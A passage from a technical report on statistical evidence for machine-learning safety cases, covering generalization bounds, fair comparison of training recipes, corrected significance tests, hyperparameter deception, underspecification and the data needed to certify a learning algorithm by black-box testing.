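where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the weights. This also limits the expected gap between training and true loss, averaged over training sets and seeds, so it is evidence about the learning algorithm. Suppose that $L = 1$, the learning rate is 0.01 and each step uses one example. Every pass over the data then adds 0.02 to the limit, and ten passes bring it to 0.2. A developer could use this to explain why training stopped after ten epochs instead of fifty.

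The loss of a deep network is not convex, and Hardt and colleagues have a weaker result for non-convex losses. It requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to $1/t$. The limit then grows roughly like $T^q/n$, where $q$ is below 1 but approaches it as the loss becomes less smooth. When $q$ is close to 1, the limit reaches about 100% after a single pass through the training data.

Random labels are also a problem for uniform stability, which has to hold for every possible training set, including a randomly labelled one. A procedure that can fit random labels, like Dziugaite and Roy's longer training run, therefore cannot have a small $\beta$, even if the developer only gives it correct labels.

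### Which design choices enter each formula

| Type of bound | Choices that affect it | Is the gap known before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of models | Number of weights, bits per weight | Yes |
| VC dimension | Architecture, including depth and number of weights | Yes |
| PAC-Bayes | Prior; other settings only through the final weights and the noise they tolerate | No |
| Stability | Learning rate, number of steps, strength of the penalty | Yes, under its assumptions |
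| Held-out test | Number of configurations compared | Yes |

The last column matters to a developer who plans to retrain, because an assurance about next month's model requires a gap that doesn't depend on how next month's training turns out. Finite-set, VC and stability bounds can provide one, but for deep networks the result is usually vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative, but the developer has to recalculate them after every training run. A held-out test likewise needs a fresh sample, or a correction for every model the developer has compared on the old one.

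### Larger networks and language models

Most of the informative bounds apply to a modified version of the network, such as one with random noise in its weights. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a bound for the original network. The developer trains a simpler substitute, calculates a bound on its error rate, and measures how often the substitute and the original disagree on unlabelled data that neither has used. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

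They tried this on ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, which had a test error of 5.8% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a compressed network as the substitute, the upper limit on that error was 35%. About 20 points came from the bound on the substitute and the rest from disagreement between the two networks. The lowest limit was 17.4%, from substitutes trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the remainder. An older type of bound, calculated from the size of the weights, gave $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ per cent.

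A plain held-out test still gives a much tighter limit. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and a measured 5.8%, the held-out formula gives a limit of about 7.4% at the same 99% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues' method has the advantage that its extra data need no labels. The method works for any original network, however the developer made it, so its result is not evidence for the network's architecture or settings.

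Their results for language models were mixed. They trained DistilBERT and GPT-2, two fairly small models, to classify product reviews as positive or negative. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, although both had test losses of about 0.01. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a similarly narrow margin for GPT-2 Small. The bound was 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and it became vacuous when the calibration sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000.

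Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds for a model with four billion weights. They started from an existing language model and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and database queries. Their bound treats the original model as fixed and counts only the bits needed to describe the change, whereas describing all four billion weights would take tens of billions of bits. In an invented example with 456,285 training problems, the size of their mathematics set, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe adds about seven percentage points to the gap.

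To make the change that small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" model in the usual way. They then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The copy kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In all four subject areas, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy but still above the original model's accuracy. The teacher has no useful guarantee, so a developer who wants one has to install the slightly less accurate copy.

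The method lets the developer find the change by any procedure. The bound would hold even with a poor learning rate or an arbitrary stopping point, so it cannot justify the choice of either. Treating the original model as fixed is also a weak point. The prior must not depend on the training problems, but a language model may have been pretrained on public mathematics problems. If so, the proof does not apply as it stands.

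Adapting a language model only by rewording its instructions leaves far fewer possibilities to count. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still gives $\ln|H| \approx 216$, which makes the simplest bound vacuous with 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this with priors that give some prompts a higher probability than others.

Tests on aviation tasks show the same dependence on network size. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, covers air traffic control speech transcription, aircraft damage detection, and collision avoidance for drones. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

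### Choosing settings with a bound

A loose bound could still help a developer choose between settings if it were loose by a similar amount for all of them. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found some support for this. They trained a small network on a tenth of the digit data more than 600 times, varying six settings such as the learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Runs with lower bounds generally had lower test errors. The correction for choosing among many runs is small. In their experiments, even 42 million combinations of settings would add less than 0.0006 to the term from which they calculate the bound.

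Their other results show how this can go wrong. With random starting weights as the prior, the training objective that gave the best bound, 21.7%, had a test error of 5.1%. Another objective, which puts less weight on the divergence, gave a bound of 36.5% but a test error of only 1.5%. A developer who chose by the bounds would have picked the network with more than three times as many errors.

Jiang and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying settings such as depth, width, batch size, learning rate and optimiser. They stopped training at the same low training loss, so that differences in test error came from generalisation. For each of more than 40 measures, they checked whether networks with a better value also generalised better. Several measures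 of the size of the weights ranked networks the wrong way round. Measures of how well a network tolerates changes to its weights, which are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, were among the best.

A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail for the setting a developer needs to choose. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore evaluated each measure by its worst performance across different kinds of change, such as a change of width or learning rate. Some measures did well on average, but none did better than chance in the worst case. A developer who wants to use a measure to choose the depth of a pedestrian detector would first have to check that it works for depth on similar data. This check requires training and testing networks of several depths, and those results would largely show which depth to choose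 without the measure.

Two theoretical results suggest that these failures are not just due to unfinished research. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examine bounds that hold for every model in a set at once. They construct tasks on which gradient descent finds a classifier with very low true error. For almost every training set, however, there is a second data set that is just as typical of the task but that the same classifier gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that covers all the classifiers training might return has to allow for such pairs of classifier and data set, so it is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only classifiers with low true error.

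*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2024) proves that, for models with very many weights, no generalization bound that depends only on the training set and the fitted model can be tight for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Even a bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account cannot be tight on all tasks if the algorithm learns certain tasks well.

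Gastpar and colleagues' results rule out a general formula that would give developers a tight bound for any network without assumptions about the data. The no-free-lunch theorems lead to a similar conclusion about learning algorithms. Gastpar and colleagues' results still allow bounds that are tight on particular tasks, and Zhu and colleagues' bound may be an example.

### Independence, changed conditions and rare cases

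The bounds that give useful numbers all assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which is rarely true of camera data. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, which would give a gap of less than 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence if they were independent. But many are near-identical frames from the same video. If every 20 frames held only as much information as one independent image, the gap would grow to about 1.2 points. This difference matters because Borg and colleagues' limit on false alarms was 0.1%. A developer can reduce the problem by treating each video sequence as one case, but this makes the sample much smaller.

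The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. A detector trained on summer roads has no guarantee in snow, however tight its bound was. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail when the data in use differ from the training data. They show that if the developer has a labelled sample from the new conditions, the penalty for the model's complexity disappears and only a term for the sample size remains. This is essentially the held-out calculation applied to a new test set. EASA's project report likewise advises applicants to supplement bounds with statistical tests and simulations of different scenarios.

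Even when both assumptions hold, these bounds limit only the average error, which can stay low even if the model fails in rare cases such as SMIRK's 1,031 images of partly visible pedestrians. If the detector had missed all of these pedestrians instead of 16%, the share of images with an error would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points, less than half the one-point gap used in the calculations above.

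The developer can calculate a separate limit for such a group, but needs enough examples of it. With 1,031 independent images, the gap is about 3.8 points. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the limits for 20 groups all hold at once, the gap for a group of this size grows to about 5.4 points. The developer also has to think of the group in advance.

Disturbances to the input, such as sensor noise or deliberate tampering, raise similar difficulties. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, develops PAC-Bayes bounds for models that combine many classifiers by majority vote. The bounds limit the average risk over possible disturbances rather than the risk under the worst one. This is reasonable for ordinary sensor noise if the developer knows how often each kind occurs, but it would not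 rule out a rare disturbance that reliably makes the system fail.

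## Experiments that compare algorithms and settings

The most direct way to find out whether ten epochs were a good choice is to train the network for five, ten and twenty epochs and compare the results. This experiment needs no assumptions about priors or smooth losses, and it works for any network that the developer can train several times. But the outcome also depends on chance, on how the developer splits the data, and on how thoroughly they tune each candidate. A developer who is careless about any of these can get a statistically significant but wrong answer.

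### Planning a fair comparison

Suppose that a team trains its pedestrian detector with recipe A and is considering recipe B, which adds artificially distorted images to the training data. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

Before training anything, the team should choose a metric and the smallest difference that would change its decision. It picks the miss rate and decides to switch to B only if B lowers that rate by at least 0.5 percentage points. B must still meet the other requirements, so the team rejects it if it raises too many false alarms or runs too slowly. The team should set the margin in advance because, with enough data, even a difference of 0.01 points can be statistically significant.

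Both recipes need the same tuning budget. Suppose that the settings make no difference, and that validation scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 50 runs will then look about 1.1 points better than average, and the best of five about 0.6 points better. If the team tries 50 settings for B but only five for A, the extra runs alone will make B seem about half a point better. Testing on fresh data would remove this bias, but if the settings do matter, the comparison would still be unfair because the team searched harder for good settings for B.

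Giving each recipe the same number of trials isn't always fair, because a recipe with six settings needs a longer search than one with two. The team can plot each recipe's best score against the number of trials, so an assessor can see whether more trials might change which recipe scores best.

Unequal tuning has misled researchers too. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimiser, trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with up to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one carefully. The alternatives' advantage was smaller than claimed, and they trained the largest models only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The ranking of two optimisers could also reverse during training, so a team that stops its comparison early to save money may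 pick the wrong one.

The team must also keep tuning separate from testing, which *nested cross-validation* does with two loops. The outer loop divides the data into, say, five parts and holds out each part in turn for testing. The inner loop repeats the whole search on the other four parts, using its own training and validation splits. The team then retrains the winning configuration on those four parts and tests it once on the held-out part. With 50 configurations and five inner splits, this takes 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 training runs for each recipe. The five searches may choose different configurations, so the result measures the recipe together with its tuning procedure, which is useful for a team that will tune again whenever it retrains.

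The team should repeat the comparison over several seeds and data splits, and pair the results by giving A and B the same split each time. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

If both standard deviations are one point and the correlation is 0.8, pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.4, so the team needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend sharing the seeds as well. Sharing the seed for the initial weights helps little if the two architectures differ, but it does no harm.

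If the team compares ten new recipes with A and none is really better, it has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, is to test each comparison at the 0.5% level. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The team sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/10, the second with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

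Finally, the team should report an interval for the difference, not just whether the difference is statistically significant. If the whole interval lies above the 0.5-point margin, the team has good evidence for switching. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 points is good evidence that switching would gain nothing worthwhile, while an interval from −0.1 to 1.1 is inconclusive. The difference is not statistically significant in either of these last two cases, so a significance test alone would not distinguish them.

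### Why overlapping training sets mislead a t-test

To calculate such an interval, the team needs to know how precise its average is. Suppose it randomly splits its data ten times, each time into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and trains both recipes on every split. On average, B's miss rate is 0.5 points lower, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. An ordinary paired t-test uses a standard error of $0.6/\sqrt{10} = 0.19$ points, which gives $t = 2.64$ and a p-value of about 0.03, so B appears to be better.

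The test assumes that the ten differences are independent. They are not, because any two of the training sets have about 90% of their examples in common, and the test sets overlap as well. If the data set happens to contain many images that suit B, B will do well on nearly every split. For $J$ differences with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

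Making more splits shrinks $\sigma^2/J$ but leaves the rest of the variance of the mean almost unchanged. The correlation also makes the differences more alike than independent ones would be, so their sample variance $S^2$ is on average only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The variance of the mean is therefore $\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ times the expected value of $S^2$, whereas the ordinary t-test uses only $\frac{1}{J}$.

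The difficulty is that nobody knows $\rho$, and the team cannot simply estimate it from the same ten results. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every problem. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose two ways to allow for the choice of training set. The simpler one assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of the data held out for testing. The estimated variance of the mean then becomes

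$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2.$$

In the example, the standard error rises to $0.6 \times \sqrt{1/10 + 1/9} = 0.28$ points:

| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.19 points | 0.28 points |
| t (9 degrees of freedom) | 2.64 | 1.81 |
| p-value | about 0.03 | about 0.10 |
| 95% interval for B's advantage | 0.07 to 0.93 points | −0.12 to 1.12 points |

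With the correction, it is unclear whether the apparent winner is better. The two tests differ more if the team makes 100 splits and gets the same average and standard deviation. The ordinary test would then give a $t$ above 8, although the team has collected no new data. The corrected standard error cannot fall below 0.2 points, however many splits the team makes.

The correction is only an approximation. Its assumed value of $\rho$ would be right if the fitted models stayed the same across splits and only the test sets overlapped, but real models change. Using the correction is still much safer than ignoring the correlation. Dietterich had already found that the uncorrected t-test on random splits, a popular test, produces too many false positives. Even a well-calibrated test is subject to Luo and Barber's limit on what a modest data set can show about an algorithm.

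### How much results vary, and why

A team that can repeat an experiment only a few times needs to know which sources of randomness to vary. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the effect of each source on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They trained the model 200 times for each source, changing only that source. They also ran 20 complete searches over the settings with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. The experiments on variance took about eight years of GPU time.

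Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the examples had about the same effect as changing the weights, and so, on average, did repeating the search over settings. The shares don't add up to the total, because the sources interact. The total was about as large as the improvement researchers typically report when they announce a new best result.

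Runs that differ only in their initial weights share the same data split and settings, so their results are correlated and the formula for correlated differences applies here too. If the correlation is 0.2, even a thousand runs are no better than five independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate than two fully independent repetitions would have. Varying the data splits gave estimates as precise as those from two to ten independent repetitions, and varying everything except the search over settings gave estimates as precise as those from two to 100, depending on the task.

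A fully independent repetition takes a long time because it includes a new search. One hundred such repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a single search followed by 100 training runs that varied everything else. The faster procedure is the sensible choice for most teams, although it can favour a recipe whose one search happened to go well.

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated how often three common ways of picking a winner go wrong:

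| Rule for declaring A better than B | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher by a typical published margin in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| A's average over 50 runs is higher by the same margin | under 5% | about 90% |
| A beats B often enough in 50 paired runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Most of the problems with comparing averages come from the fixed margin. It stays the same however many runs the team makes, so the extra precision from additional runs is wasted. A t-test adjusts its threshold to the variance and the number of runs.

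The rule in the bottom row, which Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, uses the share of paired runs that A wins. The team calculates a 95% interval for this share by repeatedly resampling the pairs. It declares A better if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%. To keep both kinds of error at 5% when the true share is 75%, the team needs

$$N \ge \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{6\,(0.75 - 0.5)^2} \approx 29$$

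paired runs. If the true share is only 55%, the number rises above 700.

This rule suits research benchmarks better than safety decisions. The upper end of the interval can exceed 75% even when A's true share of wins is much lower, so passing the test does not establish that A wins three times in four. The share also doesn't reflect the size of each win. A recipe that beats another by 0.1 points in three-quarters of runs but loses by three points in the rest passes easily once there are enough runs. Its average is worse, and the models from its bad runs may be the ones that hurt someone. A developer of a safety-critical system should therefore also report the average difference and the worst runs.

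The method also requires control over training. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a purchased model, because the buyer can vary only the test data. Full control may still not make the results repeatable. The same researchers got different results with different GPU models and software versions, and could not make their image-outlining model exactly reproducible even with every seed fixed.

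### Search ranges that reverse the conclusion

A team can follow all of this advice and still get an answer that depends on which settings it chose to search. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this by repeating a well-known comparison of optimisers. Wilson and colleagues (2017) had found that plain stochastic gradient descent gave better test accuracy than Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with the VGG16 network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they tuned only the learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had done, Adam did worse. When they also tuned $\varepsilon$, a small constant in Adam's formula that most people leave at its default value, Adam did about as well as the other optimisers.

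Part of the explanation is that Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size plus $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than that measure, every weight gets the same step size, and Adam behaves almost exactly like gradient descent with momentum. The best values in Cooper and colleagues' search were around $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$, compared with the usual default of $10^{-8}$. One could reasonably argue that Adam with such a large $\varepsilon$ is not really Adam, in which case the original claim should have been about Adam with a small $\varepsilon$. Cooper and colleagues themselves say that narrower claims would help to avoid the problem.

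Their other example needs no unusual settings. They trained a language model with two forms of momentum, Nesterov and heavy ball, and ran each search ten times. Nesterov looked better when the search covered learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball looked better when it covered only 10, 20, 30 and 40. A team using either set of learning rates could have published its result with error bars. Running more seeds would not have resolved the disagreement, because it came from the choice of learning rates.

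Cooper and colleagues call this *hyperparameter deception* and model it with an imaginary demon. The demon may run as many searches as it can fit into an expected time $t$, choose the ranges and seeds, and delete any results it dislikes. Let $p$ be a claim such as "gradient descent beats Adam". They write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the reader concludes $p$" and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can reliably bring this about within time $t$". A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if

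$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right),$$

which means that the demon cannot lead the reader to $p$ if it could also have led the reader to the opposite. They use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, because there is no natural probability distribution over the ranges that a researcher might choose.

The general defence is to be more sceptical. Let $\mathcal{B}_n$ stand for the conclusions of a naive reader, who trusts the results as shown. A sceptical reader accepts $p$ only if the naive reader would accept it and the demon could not have led the naive reader to $\neg p$ within time $t$. To prove that this works, suppose the demon can get the sceptic to accept $p$. Then it cannot get the naive reader to accept $\neg p$ within time $t$. The sceptic accepts only what the naive reader accepts, so the demon cannot get the sceptic to accept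 $\neg p$ either.

Nobody can check every search that the demon might run, so Cooper and colleagues also prove a practical version for random search. The developer draws settings at random from a chosen distribution, divides the trials into $R$ groups of $K$, and accepts only the conclusions that every group supports. This is safe from deception if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where $\gamma$ limits how far apart two permitted search distributions can be. No setting may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one as under another. Suppose that each trial takes one unit of time, the demon has 10,000 units and $K = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an honest developer needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. With $\gamma = 1$, the number rises to about 47,000 trials, more than the demon itself could run.

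The restriction on $\gamma$ greatly limits the theorem's use. A search that keeps $\varepsilon$ at its default and one that varies it are infinitely far apart by this measure, so the guarantee does not cover the choice that reversed the comparison with Adam. For the guarantee to apply, developers would first have to agree roughly on which settings to search. Cooper and colleagues also stress that the guarantee concerns consistency, not truth, and a reader who never draws any conclusions would satisfy it.

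They relaxed the defence to save computing time when they tried it on the Adam comparison. They ran 200 random trials for each optimiser, then repeatedly drew 11 results and took the majority verdict. In 79% of the draws, the verdict was that gradient descent did not beat Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept this verdict, but one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion. The theorem requires unanimity, so its guarantee does not cover the relaxed version.

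The practical advice is more useful for a safety case than the theorem. Developers should state the ranges they searched and explain why they chose them. They should also widen each range until performance gets worse, because a best value at the edge of the range suggests a better one lies outside it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats this call for openness and adds that no single defence suits every task. However, assessors may have trouble getting this information because, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, companies often treat the settings of proprietary models as confidential.

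### Ablation and sensitivity analysis

The comparisons so far have been between whole recipes, but an assessor may also want to know which parts of a recipe are responsible for its performance. In an *ablation*, the developer removes one component, trains again and measures the change. Borg and colleagues in effect did an ablation of SMIRK when they reported results with and without its anomaly detector, though they didn't need to retrain. The detector was needed to keep false alarms within the limit, but it also made the system miss more pedestrians.

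An ablation measures what a component adds when everything else is in place. This can be misleading if components overlap. Suppose that a team tries distorted training images and a lower learning rate in all four combinations, and gets these miss rates:

| | Usual learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No distorted images | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Distorted images | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Removing either component from the full recipe lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so neither appears to matter much in a standard ablation, but removing both lowers it by 2.2 points. Adding either component alone to the plain recipe raises the score by two points, so a team that started there might expect a gain of four points from adding both, when the actual gain is 2.2.

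The interaction is $3.8 - 4.0 - 4.0 + 6.0 = 1.8$ points. It would be zero if the two effects simply added together. AMLAS requires a team to show that a new combination does not reduce the benefit of any technique. The recipe in the table would not meet this requirement, because the gain from distorted images drops from 2.0 points to 0.2. The team can discover this only by running the combinations. Ten components give 1,024 combinations, so developers usually test a planned selection, assuming that interactions among three or more components are small.

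Removing a component can also make the other settings unsuitable. If a team removes the layers that keep a network's internal signals at a steady scale, the old learning rate may be far too high, and training may fail for that reason alone. Retuning after each removal makes the comparison fairer, but then every ablation takes as much computation as a new search. For very large models, developers usually run ablations on small versions instead.

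*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the result changes as a setting varies. Suppose a detector's miss rate stays between 3.0% and 3.2% for every learning rate from 0.005 to 0.02. The developer can then justify 0.01 without claiming that it is the best value, and a modest change in the data is unlikely to make it a bad one. If the miss rate instead doubles at 0.012, then 0.01 is a fragile choice even if it gave the best score. Engineers have run such sweeps for aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

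Varying one setting at a time misses interactions, just as a single ablation does. A global analysis varies all the settings together and divides the variance of the results among the settings and their interactions. If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, each component accounts for about 37% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 25%. These shares depend on the ranges the developer chose. The learning rate will seem to have little effect if the developer varies it only slightly, so the ranges need as much justification as they do in a search.

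### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A well-run comparison can establish which algorithm and settings give the better average score on data like the test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that models with equally good scores on such data can still behave differently elsewhere, and calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many such models.

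One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$ per day, so the early data determine only this difference. With invented numbers, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ give a growth rate of 0.3, and so do $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so no amount of testing on early data could tell them apart. But one predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the other predicts 58%. Which version training returns depends on where the search for $\beta$ and $D$ starts.

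Neural networks have millions of weights that the data may not fully determine. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on the ordinary images were not reliably the best on the pixelated ones. A larger network, pre-trained on 300 million images, was more accurate but had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with strongly altered contrast.

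These corruptions were at the benchmark's highest intensity, and a classifier that is right only a fifth of the time is useless whichever seed produced it. Under changed brightness, where the first network still reached 61% accuracy, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The variation between seeds therefore depends heavily on the type of disturbance, and a developer cannot assume it will be as large for fog or low sun as it was for pixelation.

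The medical examples are closer to real use, but the evidence is more limited. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The copies performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a camera that was absent from the training data. The test set for that camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the greater variation ($p = 0.007$). Copies of a system that classifies skin conditions differed noticeably in accuracy on some skin types. Chance could easily explain most of this variation, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the one clearer result ($p = 0.03$) as exploratory.

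Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that initial weights are a minor source of variance applies to scores on ordinary test data. In unfamiliar conditions, the seed can matter much more, so stable test scores over five seeds do not mean that the five models are interchangeable.

This limits what a test score can justify. If recipe B has a lower miss rate than A on daytime images, the result supports B for daytime driving within the operational design domain but is weak evidence about B at dusk. A single B model that does well at dusk is also weak evidence about the recipe. D'Amour and colleagues likewise conclude that their own stress tests describe individual models, not architectures or learning algorithms. To claim that B performs better in poor light, a developer would have to train several models with each recipe and compare them all on images taken in poor light.

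A developer who freezes the model needs to run the stress tests only on that model, but one who retrains has to repeat them on each new model. If models trained from some seeds fail, the developer can train several and install the one that does best, but then needs new images of the same conditions to measure its performance fairly.

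## How much data the statistical tests need

Testing every new model is slow and expensive, so a developer who retrains each month would rather show once that the learning algorithm reliably produces good models. Luo and Barber calculate how much data this would take if the developer makes no assumptions about the algorithm or the data, and for most projects it is far more than anyone will collect.

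### What a black-box test can do

In a *black-box test*, such as cross-validation, the assessor can run the learning algorithm but cannot read its code. The assessor starts with $N$ labelled examples and can build training sets by resampling them, altering them or inventing new ones. They can also choose the seeds, inspect each fitted model in full, and use what they learn to design the next run. They can repeat this any finite number of times.

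The assessor either certifies that the algorithm risk (the average error over training sets and seeds) is below a limit $\tau$, or declines to. Luo and Barber require that if the risk is $\tau$ or more, the assessor certifies the algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$. This must hold for every possible algorithm and every distribution of data. An $\alpha$ of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence.

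Their main theorem limits the test's *power*, which is the probability of certifying an algorithm that deserves it. If the loss has a fixed maximum, then, apart from a correction that vanishes as $N$ grows,

$$P(\text{certify}) \le \alpha\left(\frac{R_{\max} - R_n(A)}{R_{\max} - \tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of one training set, $R_n(A)$ is the algorithm risk, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest risk a model could have, which is usually close to 1 for an error rate. The exponent $N/n$ is roughly the number of separate training sets the data could fill. The number of training runs does not appear in the formula, so doing more runs cannot make up for a lack of data.

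Luo and Barber give an example in which two classes are equally common and the assessor only wants to show that the algorithm does better than guessing. The assessor has enough data for one training set and one test case. Even if the algorithm always produces perfect models, the test's power is at most about $2\alpha$, or 10% when $\alpha$ is 5%. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, the power cannot exceed $\alpha$, so the test is no better than certifying algorithms at random.

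### 299 test cases or 299 training sets

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a fitted model's error rate is below 1%. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors in $k$ independent, fresh test cases is at most $0.99^k$, which first drops below 5% at $k = 299$. The developer therefore needs 299 test cases without an error.

For a learning algorithm, one trial consists of a fresh training set and a fresh test case. The developer trains a model, tests it on the single case, and starts again with new data. The probability of an error in each trial is exactly the algorithm risk, so the developer again needs 299 trials without an error. With 10,000 examples in each training set, the difference in cost is enormous:

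| | Fitted model | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | One fresh test case | A fresh training set and one fresh test case |
| Error-free trials needed | 299 | 299 |
| Training runs for the test | 0 | 299 |
| Labelled examples for the test | 299 | 2,990,299 |

Testing each model on a thousand cases instead of one would measure that model's error much more precisely, but it would provide no information about the models that other training sets would have produced. Luo and Barber prove that the simple test, which uses one case per model, is close to the best possible when the loss only records whether an error occurred. For an algorithm that never makes errors, their theorem limits the power of any test to about 5% with data for one training set, 14% with data for 100, and 37% with data for 200. The limit reaches 100% only with data for about 299 training sets.

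A developer with just 10,000 examples could divide them into 299 groups, each with 32 training examples and one test case. This would validly test how well the algorithm learns from 32 examples, but the result would be of little use to someone who plans to train on 10,000.

Even 299 trials may be too few, because a single error means failure. If the true error rate is 0.5%, well below the limit, the chance of getting through 299 trials without an error is only 22%. The developer can plan a longer test that allows a few errors. This is usually practical if each trial needs one more test image, but not if it needs another 10,000 training images.

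### The idea behind the proof

The proof uses an algorithm that always produces perfect models and a sabotaged copy of it. The copy behaves identically unless its training set contains one particular image, the trigger, in which case it returns a model that is always wrong. If about one image in a million is the trigger, a training set of 10,000 images contains it with a probability of 1%. The copy therefore has an average error of 1%, and the assessor may certify it at most 5% of the time.

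An assessor with 10,000 images has a 99% chance of not having the trigger among them. Inventing new images doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible images and so always one the assessor will almost certainly never try. Without the trigger, both algorithms give the same result in every run, so the assessor has to treat them alike. The probability of certifying the good algorithm is therefore at most about $5\%/0.99$. With enough data for $N/n$ training sets, the limit becomes $5\%/0.99^{N/n}$, which is the theorem's bound for this example. The assessor needs about three million images for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

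Nobody expects a developer to hide such a trigger, but an ordinary fault could have a similar effect. For example, a corrupted image could contain values so large that they ruin the whole training run. An assessor who has never seen such an image cannot rule this out by running the algorithm on other images.

### Stable algorithms and comparisons between algorithms

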